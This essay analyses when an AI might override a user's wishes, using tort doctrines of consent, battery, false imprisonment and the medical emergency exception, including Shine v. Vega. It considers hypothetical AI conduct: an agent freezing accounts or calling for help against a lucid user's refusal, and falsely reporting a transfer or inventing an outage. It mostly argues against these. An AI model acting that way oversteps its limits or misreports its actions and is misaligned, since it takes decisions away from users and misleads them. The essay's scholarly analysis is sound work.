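# Emergency Exception and Implied Consent as Models for When an AI May Override a User's Wishes

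## What it means for an AI to act against a user's wishes

People sometimes tell an AI system that they are in danger, for example from an overdose they have taken, or ask it to do something that would ruin them, such as transferring their life savings to a stranger. Doctors, rescuers and courts faced similar problems long before AI. Over more than a century, they developed rules for acting on people who have not agreed, and a few for acting on people who have refused. Those rules bear on a question AI developers now face, which is whether an AI may prevent harm by acting against what a present user says. A present user is one who is in contact with the AI and able to answer it. An override is an act by an AI that goes against what the user has said they want. Declining to help is not an override, because the user is still free to do the thing another way.

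### Chatbots, agents and three cases

How far an AI could override a user depends on what it can do. A chatbot produces text, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on that text, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model wrote. An AI agent can cause harm directly because it takes actions in the world through tools and accounts, often over many steps. The index covers thirty deployed products, each of which had to meet four criteria. An agent had to do most of its work independently while still relying on the user for critical decisions; pursue a high-level goal by planning, with at least three tool calls of its own; have write access to a computer and a choice of tools; and handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. One such product, ChatGPT Agent, has a remote browser, a terminal for running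 code and connections to outside services such as Google Drive (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

When a user is about to do something dangerous, a chatbot can argue with them, and the company that runs it may be able to contact someone. An agent may also have the login to the user's bank, which would let it act directly. Three cases show the difference.

In Case 1, a user tells a chatbot that they have taken an overdose and then stops replying. The user may be unconscious, or may have closed the app or gone to find help. They have not said whether anyone should come, and the AI can no longer ask.

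Case 2 has the same opening message and the same overdose as Case 1, but this time the user replies lucidly and refuses to let the AI contact anyone. Whether a lucid reply is enough to show capacity, meaning the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time, is a separate question.

Case 3 involves an agent with access to a bank account. At night, the user tells it to send their savings to someone the agent believes is a fraudster. ("Believes" is shorthand. Staufer and colleagues use "pursue" and "choose" in the same way, without attributing human-like intentions to the software.) The harm would come through the agent's own action, whereas in the overdose cases nobody has asked the AI to do anything harmful, so it has no harmful request to decline. The timing also matters because relatives and bank staff are harder to reach at night.

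### Consent, battery and false imprisonment

Mary Schloendorff entered a New York hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. She said she agreed to an examination under ether and told the staff not to operate, but surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Her doctors disputed this account, but the judges had to accept it as true for the appeal. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), the New York Court of Appeals held that every mentally sound adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault and owes damages. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held the surgeons responsible. The judges also recognised an emergency exception for an unconscious patient who needs surgery before anyone can obtain consent.

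Lawyers now usually call this wrong battery, which means intentionally touching someone without consent in a way that is harmful or offensive to a reasonable sense of dignity. Battery is a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue, and it does not require an injury. In *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*, Simons and Cardi (2018) give the example of a practical joker who sprays a stranger with a water gun after carelessly misjudging what the stranger has consented to. The joker is liable for battery, while a driver who goes 50 miles per hour over the limit, loses control and kills someone is liable only for negligence. Simons and Cardi explain this oddity partly by the interests at stake and partly by the fact that intentional torts mostly reject the test of reasonableness on which negligence law depends. A defendant accused of negligence can argue that a reasonable person would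 have done the same, but that argument generally fails against a claim of battery.

A doctor who treats a patient against her wishes can be liable for battery even if he meant well. In 1979 an emergency doctor in Ontario gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash and carried a card refusing transfusions. The trial judge found that the doctor had acted "promptly, professionally and was well-motivated throughout", and that he may well have saved her life. The Ontario Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld an award of $20,000 for battery in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). *Failure to Obtain Consent (Battery)*, a teaching text for army medical staff, describes the case of a Mrs. Privette, who was awake. She had asked for the hospital's chief of surgery to attend her operation, and when nobody could find him she said she did not want to go on. Her gynaecologist went ahead.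 The court found the gynaecologist liable for battery and treated as irrelevant the jury's finding that he had not operated negligently.

A doctor's good intentions do affect the legal consequences of treating a patient without consent. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), a case about unauthorised surgery on a patient's ear, the Minnesota Supreme Court treated the surgeon's good faith and the benefit of the operation as relevant to the amount of damages. Louisiana State University's law school notes in its materials on medical consent that a physician who treats a refusing patient for the patient's benefit is unlikely to face a criminal charge. It adds that it does not endorse this, and that treating a patient who refuses requires a court's authority.

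The tort of false imprisonment protects freedom of movement in much the same way. In August 1982 the relatives of William Eilers, a 24-year-old member of an authoritarian religious group, hired "deprogrammers" to break his attachment to it. They seized him outside a clinic in Minnesota and held him for five and a half days, handcuffing him to a bed for at least two of them. His family said they feared suicide, but a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him three weeks earlier and found no sign of danger. In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota named three elements of the tort: words or acts intended to confine a person, actual confinement, and the person's awareness of it. The court did not accept good motives as a defence. It also rejected Eilers's apparent consent after several days as a defence, because he had no way out and many captives would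 feign agreement.

The deprogrammers then argued necessity, a defence that can make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. The defence required them to have reasonably believed that physical injury was imminent, to have confined the person only for as long as it took to bring them to the proper authorities, and to have used the least restrictive means of preventing the harm. The judge assumed in the defendants' favour that the danger was real, but they still lost because in five and a half days they had not tried the police, a doctor or commitment proceedings.

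Someone can be liable for confining a person without wanting to, if they know that their act will confine that person. Simons and Cardi, who drafted a new volume on intentional torts to persons for the American Law Institute (ALI), a body that publishes systematic statements of American law, give the example of someone who locks a door to keep one person out, knowing that another is inside and can no longer leave. In ALI's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026), Cardi explains that the volume widens the definition of confinement to include confinement by a mere assertion of legal authority. An agent that controlled the electronic locks of a house could plainly confine the person inside.

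### Five steps of increasing interference

Most of what an AI can do about a dangerous disclosure or instruction falls well short of touching or confining anyone. The options run from mild to severe:

1. Informing or urging: the AI points out a danger, offers the number of a crisis line or argues against a plan.
2. Declining to help: the AI openly refuses to carry out all or part of an instruction.
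3. Delaying or asking for confirmation: the AI holds an instruction until the user repeats it or some time has passed.
4. Telling another person: the AI, or the company that runs it, alerts a relative, a bank, a doctor or the police.
5. Acting on the world against an instruction: the AI uses its tools to do what the user has forbidden or to undo what the user has ordered, for example by freezing an account.

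Delay ranks above refusal, even though a delay often ends with the user getting their way, because the AI keeps control of the user's business instead of stepping aside.

Warning a user does not override their wishes, because they still have the same choice and know more about it. OpenAI made "human agency" one of five core values when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A truthful warning fits that description. An AI that invents a bank outage to stop a transfer takes the decision away from the user, even though it appears only to be giving information.

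An AI that declines a request does not override the user's wishes. The law of battery protects patients from surgery without consent, but it does not require a surgeon to operate on request. Likewise, a user's authority over their own savings does not oblige every tool to move the money. Developers already design their models to refuse some requests. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) directs OpenAI's models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or "safe completion", a reply kept within safety limits. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Anthropic wants its Claude models to be able to refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic itself, as a "conscientious objector" would.

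A conscientious objector refuses openly, which matters because a user who knows about the refusal can look for another way to act. If the agent in Case 3 falsely reported that it had sent the money, the user would have no reason to look for another way to send it, and the false report would be an override. An open refusal can still do harm, for instance to someone who relies on an agent to pay the rent on time. That harm would be a reason to call the refusal wrong, but the refusal would not override the user's decision.

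Delay is a borderline case of acting against a user's wishes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for September 2025 set out the principle that agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches, and asking the user to confirm a large transfer is consistent with that. The user still decides as long as confirming ends the delay. If the agent keeps waiting after the user confirms, it is refusing, and if it hides the wait, it is overriding the user.

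Telling another person is different, even though the AI neither touches nor confines the user. In one case, a man reported crimes to the police and gave his honest but mistaken opinion that the plaintiff was the robber. The California Supreme Court held that he had not taken an active part in the arrest, so an honest report is not in itself false imprisonment. But that ruling concerns liability for an arrest, and the user in Case 2 has a different complaint. An alert permanently overrides the user's decision about who should know of the overdose, because a parent or hospital can't be made to forget. It may also bring people who have the power to touch and confine the user.

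Acting against an instruction goes further, because the AI replaces the user's decision about their own affairs with its own. Another of OpenAI's September 2025 principles likens an agent to a consultant working under a Scope of Work. The agent's scope of autonomy covers only the actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. An agent that freezes an account after its owner has told it to leave the account alone has no such agreement. Like the surgeons in Schloendorff, it has acted on what belongs to someone else after that person said no. As the cases on battery and false imprisonment show, good intentions are not a substitute for agreement, and the agent needs some recognised justification. A bank balance may deserve less protection than a body, so a weaker justification may be enough for money than for surgery, but the user is still owed one.

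Developers' general statements about good judgment do not authorize an AI to override a user's wishes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply, and expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for good judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address, along with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Case 1 is such a situation because the user has left no instruction about help, whereas in Cases 2 and 3 the user has given one.

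### Why look to medicine and rescue

Medicine and rescue are natural places to look for a justification. Emergency doctors regularly meet people in danger who cannot answer and others who refuse help. They usually know more about the danger than the patient does, and they have little time. When a doctor goes ahead and the patient sues, a court has to decide who was right in that case. More than a century of such decisions has produced fine distinctions, including one between a patient who is silent and a patient who refuses. But the judges and legislators behind these rules had in mind a human rescuer at the bedside, who could take a pulse, ask a second question and answer in court for the result. The judges in Schloendorff's case could place the blame on physicians, whose profession bound them by an oath and by "stringent penalties". A chatbot has taken no oath and has no licence to lose,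 and often its only evidence is what the user types.

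## Implied, presumed and hypothetical consent

Consent is the simplest justification for touching or confining someone, because a person who agrees to an act usually has no legal claim over it. When no one can show that the person agreed, lawyers often rely on "implied consent". A developer whose AI called an ambulance for an unwilling user might do the same. But courts use that term for several different things, nearly all of which require that the person did not object.

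### Five meanings of "implied consent"

Simons (2024) complains in *The Role of Tort Theory in the Third Restatement of Torts* that courts call almost any consent "implied" unless the person put it into words. He finds five separate ideas under the label: actual consent inferred from conduct, apparent consent, presumed consent, the emergency doctrine, and consent the law attributes to someone for policy reasons.

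Actual consent is a person's willingness to let something happen. Simons calls it the "gold standard" in a 2017 draft paper, *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. The willingness may be express, as when a patient signs a form, or a court may infer it from conduct, as when she lets a doctor examine her at an annual physical. It can also be grudging. A host who invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of duty, hoping he will decline, has still consented to the visit.

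Apparent consent protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes that another person is willing. Simons adapts an example from *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), in which a ship's passenger joins a line for vaccination and holds out her arm. Her outstretched arm is evidence of actual consent if she wants the injection. But in the example she has told a friend that she is unwilling, so she does not actually consent. The nurse is still not liable, having had good reason to think she did. Simons suggests imagining that the passenger later takes a truth serum and is asked whether she was willing at the time. If she says no, the nurse can rely only on apparent consent.

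An honest belief is not enough for apparent consent if the belief is unreasonable. Simons gives the example of a man who keeps kissing his date despite her repeated protests because he sincerely thinks she does not mean them. He is liable for battery. An AI that treated the refusal in Case 2 as insincere would likewise need reasonable grounds for that belief.

Presumed consent covers cases where the actor knows the other person has not agreed. For example, two acquaintances go camping, one falls asleep by the fire and starts to shiver, and the other puts a sleeping bag over him. Simons thinks the second camper is not liable, because the camper was justified in acting without asking and had no reason to think the sleeper would have objected. The law normally requires people to ask when they can. If no justification were needed, Simons warns, a doctor could rely on an accurate estimate of what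 patients typically want instead of asking the patient.

Simons considers the emergency doctrine an especially strong instance of presumed consent, because the person's life or health is at stake and there is no time to ask. For example, if a pedestrian stops in the road to read a text message and a stranger tackles him out of the path of a car, breaking his arm, the stranger is not liable.

Consent attributed by law, also called implied-in-law or constructive consent, is the only one of the five that can apply even when the person objects. Simons's example is a man who boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody may touch him. Another passenger hears this and brushes past him anyway to make room. In the 2017 paper Simons defended a narrow version of the category for such cases, which applies only if a reasonable person would agree to the contact, the intrusion is trivial, and the social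 benefit of not asking is much greater than the intrusion. He conceded that the category "sits uneasily" among the others.

A 2015 outline of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of American tort law for judges, included a section on implied-in-law consent, but the draft sent to members in 2019 did not. Section 12 of that draft recognises only actual consent, apparent consent, presumed consent and the emergency doctrine. Comment d advises courts to stop using the term "implied consent", which it calls "broad and highly ambiguous", and to name the particular doctrine they are applying. The draft would still protect the passenger who brushes past the man on the bus, but on the ground that the contact was minor and socially justifiable.

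Members approved section 12 in 2019 and the section on emergencies in 2021, and ALI published the finished volume in April 2026. Simons has since gone further, arguing in the abstract of a new article, which LexBlog (2026) reprinted, that courts should drop implied-in-law consent "entirely" and that the unqualified term "implied consent" is too vague to be useful.

Only attributed consent remains for the user in Case 2, who is lucid and refuses help. The user is not willing, does not appear willing, and has given the AI every reason to think they would say no if asked again. Even the narrow version of attributed consent that Simons once defended covered only trivial intrusions, such as a brush on a bus, which would not include an ambulance crew at the door.

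### Breath tests and terms of service

Attributed consent is most familiar from drink-driving law. Every American state has a statute that treats driving as consent to a breath or blood test if the police suspect the driver of drinking. Simons calls this consent "largely fictional". Drivers choose to drive, and some know about the condition, but that does not mean they willingly accept it.

These laws also have less force against a driver who refuses than their name suggests. The usual penalty is the loss of a driving licence, so a driver can still refuse and accept the penalty. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the police to require a breath test without a warrant after a drink-driving arrest, but not a blood test. It based the breath test on the long-standing power to search people under arrest, so it did not need to rely on the driver's implied consent.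 On the argument that drivers consent to blood tests, the Court wrote that "there must be a limit to the consequences" that motorists are taken to accept by driving.

An AI company could try something similar with its terms of service. Suppose the terms let an agent freeze a payment or call emergency services whenever it judges the user to be in danger, even if the user objects. The user clicks "accept", and a year later the agent freezes a payment over the user's objection. Did the user consent to the freeze by accepting the terms?

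There is a serious argument that users consented by clicking. The click was deliberate, and they could have chosen another service. Simons thinks consent can be valid even when people misunderstand its legal effect. He imagines a footballer who wrongly believes he can sue over ordinary tackles unless he signs a release. The footballer has still consented to the tackles. People can also agree in advance to much worse things than a frozen payment. Simons describes a horror attraction, based on a real one, whose customers pay the staff to tie them up, slap them and hold them under water. He expects a court would reject a customer's claim afterwards.

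But the footballer knows what a tackle is, and the customers of the horror attraction have read a full description of what the staff will do. Few users know what is in their terms of service. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, traces click-to-agree consent to "notice and choice", a 1960s doctrine that only required companies to disclose what they did with people's information and ask them to agree. Singh, a computer scientist, argues that people accept whatever terms a company offers because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. His criteria for good consent include attention, true and complete beliefs, and freedom from the other party's power. A user who scrolled past the clause on frozen payments fails at least the first two. They are neither willing nor unwilling to have a payment frozen, because they have never thought about it.

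The click may still matter in contract law, which depends more on what people outwardly agree to than on what they privately accept. A court might hold that the terms limit what the user can claim from the company, but that would not show that the user was willing to have the agent act.

Even a user who had read every word of the terms could change their mind. The horror attraction gives its customers a safe word that ends the experience at once, and Simons treats this as part of what makes their advance agreement acceptable. A user who tells an agent to leave a payment alone has, in effect, used the safe word. Terms that let the agent carry on anyway remove a protection that helped make the agreement acceptable. The case for consent is much stronger when a user deliberately writes an instruction to bind their future self, as patients do in an advance directive, than when they click through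 a standard form.

The Restatement also has a more general reason for rejecting attributed consent. If an act should be lawful even though the person objected, the court should identify the rule that makes it lawful, such as self-defence or necessity, each of which has conditions. William Eilers's captors lost because they could not meet the conditions for necessity. They would not have had to meet any conditions if the court had simply declared that he consented. Simons worried in 2017 that a broad doctrine of attributed consent would become an "all-purpose privilege" and displace the narrower defences. A clause in a company's terms could have the same effect, except that the company would have written the privilege for itself.

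### The argument from hypothetical consent

A defender of overrides could admit that the user never agreed and argue that the user *would* have agreed. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A reasonable person in this user's condition would agree to the intervention.
2. Acting on what someone would agree to respects them, much as acting on their actual agreement does.
3. So the AI may intervene.

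What a reasonable person would agree to is partly a matter of fact, and medicine has some figures on it. In *Presumed consent*, Bernstein, LeBrun and colleagues (2017) ask whether surgeons may operate on elderly patients with broken hips who are too confused to consent. They require incapacity, urgency and a consensus that surgery is right. For consensus, they borrow a 95% threshold from the bioethicist Robert Veatch, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Surgeons operated on 97.8% of 64,102 patients with broken hips in Britain and 94% of 165,861 American Medicare patients. But in a study from Singapore, 727 of 2,756 patients (26.4%) opted against surgery.

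A surgeon who presumed consent in that Singapore group would have been wrong about a quarter of the patients. The British and American figures also offer limited reassurance, because they record what surgeons did, which may differ from what patients would have chosen after a full discussion. Bernstein and colleagues raise the possibility that the consensus on surgery is mistaken. They add that the size of the majority isn't all that matters, since a treatment that 95% of people want might be so bad for the other 5% that the harm outweighs the benefit.

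An overdose makes it harder to choose a comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues accept that someone who needs resuscitation after a suicide attempt might have refused it, but they defend presuming consent because most people who need resuscitation have not attempted suicide. In Case 1, the AI knows that the user has taken an overdose, which may have been deliberate, so it can't rely on what unconscious people in general would want. But this user chose to tell somebody, so it is reasonable to presume that they would accept help, though the presumption is weaker than for a person who collapsed in the street.

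The word "reasonable" is also a problem because, as Simons points out, consent does not depend on whether a choice is sensible. People may agree to risky operations and turn down safe ones. What a reasonable person would accept is useful evidence when the AI knows nothing else about the user, but it becomes less useful as the AI learns more about them.

The claim that acting on hypothetical agreement respects a person faces a well-known objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them under suitable imaginary conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, and later wrote of hypothetical consent that "it is no consent at all". Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates this objection with a runner who did not win a race. Nobody would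 give her the medal just because she would have won in different conditions. Consent is a power people have over what others may do to them, and it has no effect until they use it.

Enoch sets out a second objection, that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because of something like her wish to go on living. If the transfusion is permissible because she would agree, and she would agree because she wants to live, then it is permissible because she wants to live. A doctor might as well consider her reasons directly, without asking what she would agree to.

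Enoch answers this second objection with an analogy to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance dissolve in water, but to explain some event in biology it may be enough to know that the substance dissolves. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases, then it matters only that she would agree, and the doctor need not know why.

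This answer works best when the imaginary condition is modest, such as "if she were conscious" or "if he knew about the danger". Enoch suspects that it works less well for "if he were rational", because asking what a rational version of someone would accept may just be asking what good reasons there are. The same doubt applies to the argument for overrides, which depends on what a reasonable person would accept. An AI that overrides a user on that basis may only be acting on its own view that the intervention is a good idea.

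Enoch accepts Dworkin's objection that hypothetical consent is not actual consent, but he denies that this makes it worthless. He compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion. One would have agreed to it, while the other, a Christian Scientist, would have refused it on religious grounds. Neither has consented, so if only actual consent mattered, the two cases would be alike. Enoch is sure that the cases differ morally, but not that the difference is large enough to make the transfusion right in one case and wrong in the other.

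Enoch argues that consent protects two things people value under the name of autonomy. One is non-alienation, roughly living in line with one's deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the final say over one's affairs. He thinks hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. For example, a doctor who withholds blood from an unconscious Christian Scientist acts in keeping with her commitments, even though she has not decided anything.

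If Enoch is right, the argument for overrides fails at its last step. Acting on what someone would agree to may respect them in one way and still leave them without the final say. This matters little when the person is unconscious, because they can't exercise the final say anyway, but a user who is present can.

### What an actual refusal changes

A refusal defeats presumed consent in law almost by definition, because the presumption holds only while the actor has no reason to think the person would say no, and a refusal is the strongest possible reason. Bernstein and colleagues add that doctors may presume consent only if getting a better form of it would take longer than the patient can safely wait. An AI can ask a present user in seconds, and in Case 2 it has already asked.

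The refusal also changes the odds. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who take an overdose would want an ambulance. Before the user in Case 2 speaks, the AI has good grounds to think that they want one too. Once they refuse, the relevant group is people who have taken an overdose and turned down an ambulance. Some of them will later be glad if help comes anyway, but we can't tell how many from the 95% figure.

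Enoch would give some refusals less weight than others. He contrasts the Christian Scientist with a patient who would refuse a transfusion only because she is afraid of needles, and who might well wish to be rid of that fear. If both are unconscious, he finds it much less troubling to treat the frightened patient. Simons sees some moral force in this distinction, but he does not want the law to adopt it. He would hold a doctor liable for battery for giving the frightened patient a transfusion while knowing that she had signed a form objecting to it. ALI is similarly firm on sexual consent. *A Negligence Claim for Rape*, co-written by one of the Restatement's drafters, reports that the finished text endorses the principle that "no means no", so that plaintiffs can recover if they prove that they expressed their unwillingness. An AI that gave less weight to refusals it judged shallow would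 be doing something that Simons would not allow doctors to do.

A refusal based on a mistake is a harder case. Enoch describes someone about to step onto a bridge they do not know is unstable. A bystander who does not share their language holds them back until an interpreter comes. The walker objects, but would have agreed to be held back, or given up the crossing, had they known the danger. The user in Case 3 may be in a similar position, since they presumably do not know that the recipient of their savings is a fraudster.

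But the bystander may use force only because there is no time to explain. An agent shares a language with its user and can explain its suspicion in a single message before any money moves. That supports pausing the transfer long enough to deliver the warning. If the user reads it and replies that they have considered the risk and want to go ahead, the agent no longer needs to imagine what they would choose if they knew of the danger. It can still decline to make the transfer itself, but it can't freeze the account and claim that the user would have agreed.

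David Estlund has argued that a person can fall under an authority by wrongly refusing to consent to it. On this view, the wrongful refusal is null, and the person is in the same position as if they had agreed. *Normative consent and authority* discusses this view. Someone might similarly argue that the refusal in Case 2 does not count because it is wrong to refuse an ambulance.

That would stretch a theory about authority far beyond its subject. It would also require an argument that the user has a duty to accept help, and such a duty is far from obvious when the life at stake is their own. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially open to the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If the refusal is void because refusing is wrong, then the wrongness of refusing justifies the intervention, and consent plays no part. A developer who believes users have a duty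 to accept rescue should defend that belief openly instead of calling the rescue consensual.

### Consent in robots and software agents

Researchers in human-robot interaction took up the legal categories before chatbots were widely used. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argued that robots need to reason about consent as well as people's general preferences. For example, studies had found that people dislike a robot approaching from behind, but someone in the path of a car might welcome a push from any direction. They illustrated presumed consent with a similar case, in which a bystander pushes a child out of traffic and the child's arm breaks.

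Most of the examples from Sarathy and colleagues are more ordinary. A robot waiter may clear a nearly empty mug from a place where nobody is sitting, unless a bag left on the chair suggests that the customer is coming back. They distinguish signals that grant consent from signals that deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it or attach a condition to it. A customer who holds a hand over a wine glass and says "not yet" is withholding consent only for now. They also proposed designing robots so that a change in consent can interrupt even their automatic movements. This is a useful requirement for any system that acts on people, because a robot that registers a refusal only after finishing its task has not respected it.

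Their paper relied on Simons's 2017 draft and adopted its category of attributed consent along with the rest. In their example, a driver wants to turn around at the scene of an accident and a police officer makes him wait. They called the category controversial because of its "blatant disregard" for the person's objections, but kept it on their list. Simons, the list's main legal source, has since rejected the category, so a developer who built the 2019 list into a robot today would be letting it ignore objections on a ground that Simons no longer accepts.

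Three years later Singh carried the idea from robots to software agents. He complained that AI researchers still treated consent as a box to tick and gave agents no way to represent it or reason about it. An agent that posts a photograph for its user, for instance, may need the agreement of everyone else in the picture. In his paper, a research agenda, he calls for methods to check whether an agent respects a lack of consent, and for dialogues in which an agent can ask for consent without tiring the user.

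Developers have since begun to write rules about what their agents may do, and these rules contain the same ambiguity. OpenAI's scope of autonomy covers what a user has "explicitly or implicitly" agreed to. If "implicitly" means consent inferred from conduct, the rule is sensible. A user who asks an agent to book a particular flight is plainly willing to pay the fare. If it also means whatever a reasonable user would accept, the agent could do much more, including acting against the user's stated wishes. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by following the Restatement's advice and specifying which kind of consent it means.

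## The emergency exception in medicine and its limit when the patient refuses

Hospitals routinely treat unconscious people without their consent, which tort law allows under the emergency exception. A developer who wanted a rule for when an AI may send help to someone in danger might well start with this exception. Its conditions are narrow, and one is that the patient is unable to decide. If a patient who can decide refuses treatment, the exception does not apply, however great the danger.

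### The conditions of the exception

American courts often take their statement of the emergency exception from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which did not involve an emergency. A surgeon operated on a nineteen-year-old's spine without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and the patient became paralyzed soon afterwards. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. It then described two exceptions, one of them for emergencies. The highest courts of Rhode Island and Massachusetts later relied on that description.

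The other standard source is section 892D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1979. The ALI Adviser's *Torts* page lists the emergency doctrine as section 17 of the new Restatement, but the American judges discussed here worked from the older text. Taken together, the two sources set four conditions:

1. The patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent.
2. The harm from not treating is imminent and outweighs any harm that the treatment threatens.
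3. There is no time to get consent from the patient or from a surrogate, meaning a person entitled to decide for someone who lacks capacity.
4. The doctor has no reason to believe that the patient would decline if asked.

The requirement of imminent harm limits the exception to treatment that can't wait. According to LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, the main abuse of the rule is using it to justify routine care for chronically ill people who can't consent. These patients need a legal guardian. Section 892D covers action that is "necessary or apparently necessary", so the exception still protects a doctor who reasonably but mistakenly believes that harm is imminent.

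The court in *Canterbury* expected doctors to try to get a relative's consent if possible, and to go ahead if there was too little time for a discussion. So when a patient collapses, the decision passes first to the family, and the doctor decides only if nobody entitled to decide can be reached in time.

The official comment on section 892D explains that, under the condition about declining, someone who knows from "past refusals or other circumstances" that the patient would not consent has no privilege to act. Marshall (1999), in *Shine v. Vega*, quotes that comment alongside a stricter version of the exception from Prosser and Keeton's textbook on torts, which requires both that a reasonable person would be likely to consent and that this patient probably would. The two versions give the same result for a stranger who has collapsed in the street. They can give different results when someone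 has taken an overdose, because a doctor may have no particular reason to expect a refusal and still be unable to say that the patient would *probably* agree.

A doctor who relies on the exception also has to support it with evidence. The court in *Canterbury* reasoned that the doctor is asking for an exemption from a general rule and is more likely to have the facts. Massachusetts goes further and requires the doctor to prove that the exception applied. American law is less settled about consent in general. Geisinger, in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?*, notes that the new Restatement takes no position on whether a lack of consent is part of a battery claim or whether consent is a defence. But the reasons in *Canterbury* carry over easily to AI. A company whose AI called an ambulance would hold the conversation logs and a record of the system's actions, so it would be in the best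 position to show why the AI made the call.

The doctor's authority to treat without consent ends when the patient can decide again, because the exception rests on what *Canterbury* calls the "impracticality of conferring with the patient". Once the patient wakes up and can follow a conversation, conferring is practical, so a doctor who wants to do more has to ask.

### Catherine Shine's asthma attack

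Catherine Shine was 29 and had been asthmatic for most of her life. Her father was a doctor, and she had taught herself a good deal about the illness. Her attacks came and went quickly. She had never needed intubation, in which a doctor puts a tube through the nose or mouth into the windpipe to deliver oxygen.

Early on Sunday, March 18, 1990, she had a severe attack at her sister Anna's apartment. She thought her inhaler was helping, but she agreed to go to Massachusetts General Hospital on the condition that the staff give her only oxygen. Someone at the hospital assured Anna that they would.

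The sisters arrived at about 7:00 a.m. The staff gave Catherine a mask that delivered oxygen and medication. She told Anna that the medication was giving her a headache, took the mask off and indicated that she wanted to leave. Staff drew blood at about 7:15 to measure her oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the results came back at about 7:30 and showed that she was "very sick". Jose Vega, the only attending physician in the emergency room that morning, concluded that she needed intubation. When she resisted, he agreed to try the mask for longer.

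Anna felt that nobody was listening to her sister, so she called their father, Ian Shine, in England. He told a doctor at the hospital that Catherine was well informed about her asthma and urged him to try to get her consent for any treatment. Vega later testified that Dr. Shine had asked him to wait until he could fly to Boston. Vega admitted that he had deliberately kept Catherine from learning that her father opposed intubation.

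When Anna came back, Catherine was breathing and talking more easily and was arguing heatedly with the staff. At about 7:40 the doctors left the sisters alone for a moment, and Catherine told Anna to "run". A physician and a security guard caught them at the exit doors. Vega immediately had Catherine put in four-point restraints, which hold down both arms and both legs, and staff separated her from Anna.

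The results of a second blood test, available at about 8:00, showed that Catherine had improved somewhat. Vega did not read them, and he testified that they would not have changed his mind. The intubation began at about 8:25, when she had been in restraints for about 45 minutes. Vega never discussed its risks and benefits with her. Nobody asked Anna or Dr. Shine to consent, although Anna was still in the building.

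Catherine went home the next day. Her family testified that she had nightmares, cried constantly and could not go back to work for several months. She repeatedly swore that she would never go to a hospital again. In July 1992 she had another severe attack at home but did not want to go to a hospital. Her brother called an ambulance after she lost consciousness, and she died after two days of treatment. Her father sued Vega and the hospital for negligence, battery, false imprisonment and wrongful death, among other things. He alleged that the events of 1990 had left her with an intense fear of hospitals, and that her delay in seeking help was a substantial factor in her death.

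### What the trial judge told the jury

The trial judge told the jurors several times that a patient in Massachusetts may refuse treatment "except in an emergency, life-threatening situation". If Catherine's life was in danger, the judge said, the hospital could treat her without her consent or anyone else's, "whatever her condition". The judge gave similar instructions on battery and false imprisonment. The jury found for Vega and the hospital on every count.

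On appeal, the defendants conceded that Catherine had refused, but argued that an emergency limits a patient's "abstract right" to refuse, so her competence was "largely irrelevant". Earlier law gave this argument some support. In 1980 the same court had written that treating a competent patient without consent is battery "[u]nless there is an emergency or an overriding State interest".

Marshall, writing for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, replied that the 1980 decision had not needed to define an emergency. An emergency requires both a danger to life and that the doctor can't practicably ask the patient or, if the patient is incapable, the family. A patient who is awake, capable and objecting is therefore not in the kind of emergency that removes the need for consent, however great the danger. The court added that it knew of no other court that had accepted so sweeping a privilege.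 It had already held in 1991 that the state's interest in preserving life does not override a competent adult's refusal, even when the illness is curable.

The jury should therefore have considered whether Catherine was capable of consenting and, if she was not, whether it was possible to get her family's consent. But under the instructions, jurors had nothing more to decide once they found that her life was in danger. The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

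The court did not rule that Catherine was capable or that Vega had committed battery. Vega had testified that she was too confused to appreciate how ill she was, and he took her combativeness, refusal and attempt to escape as signs of this. Her father's experts testified that she could make rational decisions and that the hospital had never properly assessed her capacity. Marshall allowed doctors and juries to count the refusal of life-saving treatment as *some* evidence of incapacity, but not conclusive evidence. If refusal were enough to prove incapacity, the right to refuse would protect only patients who agreed with their doctors.

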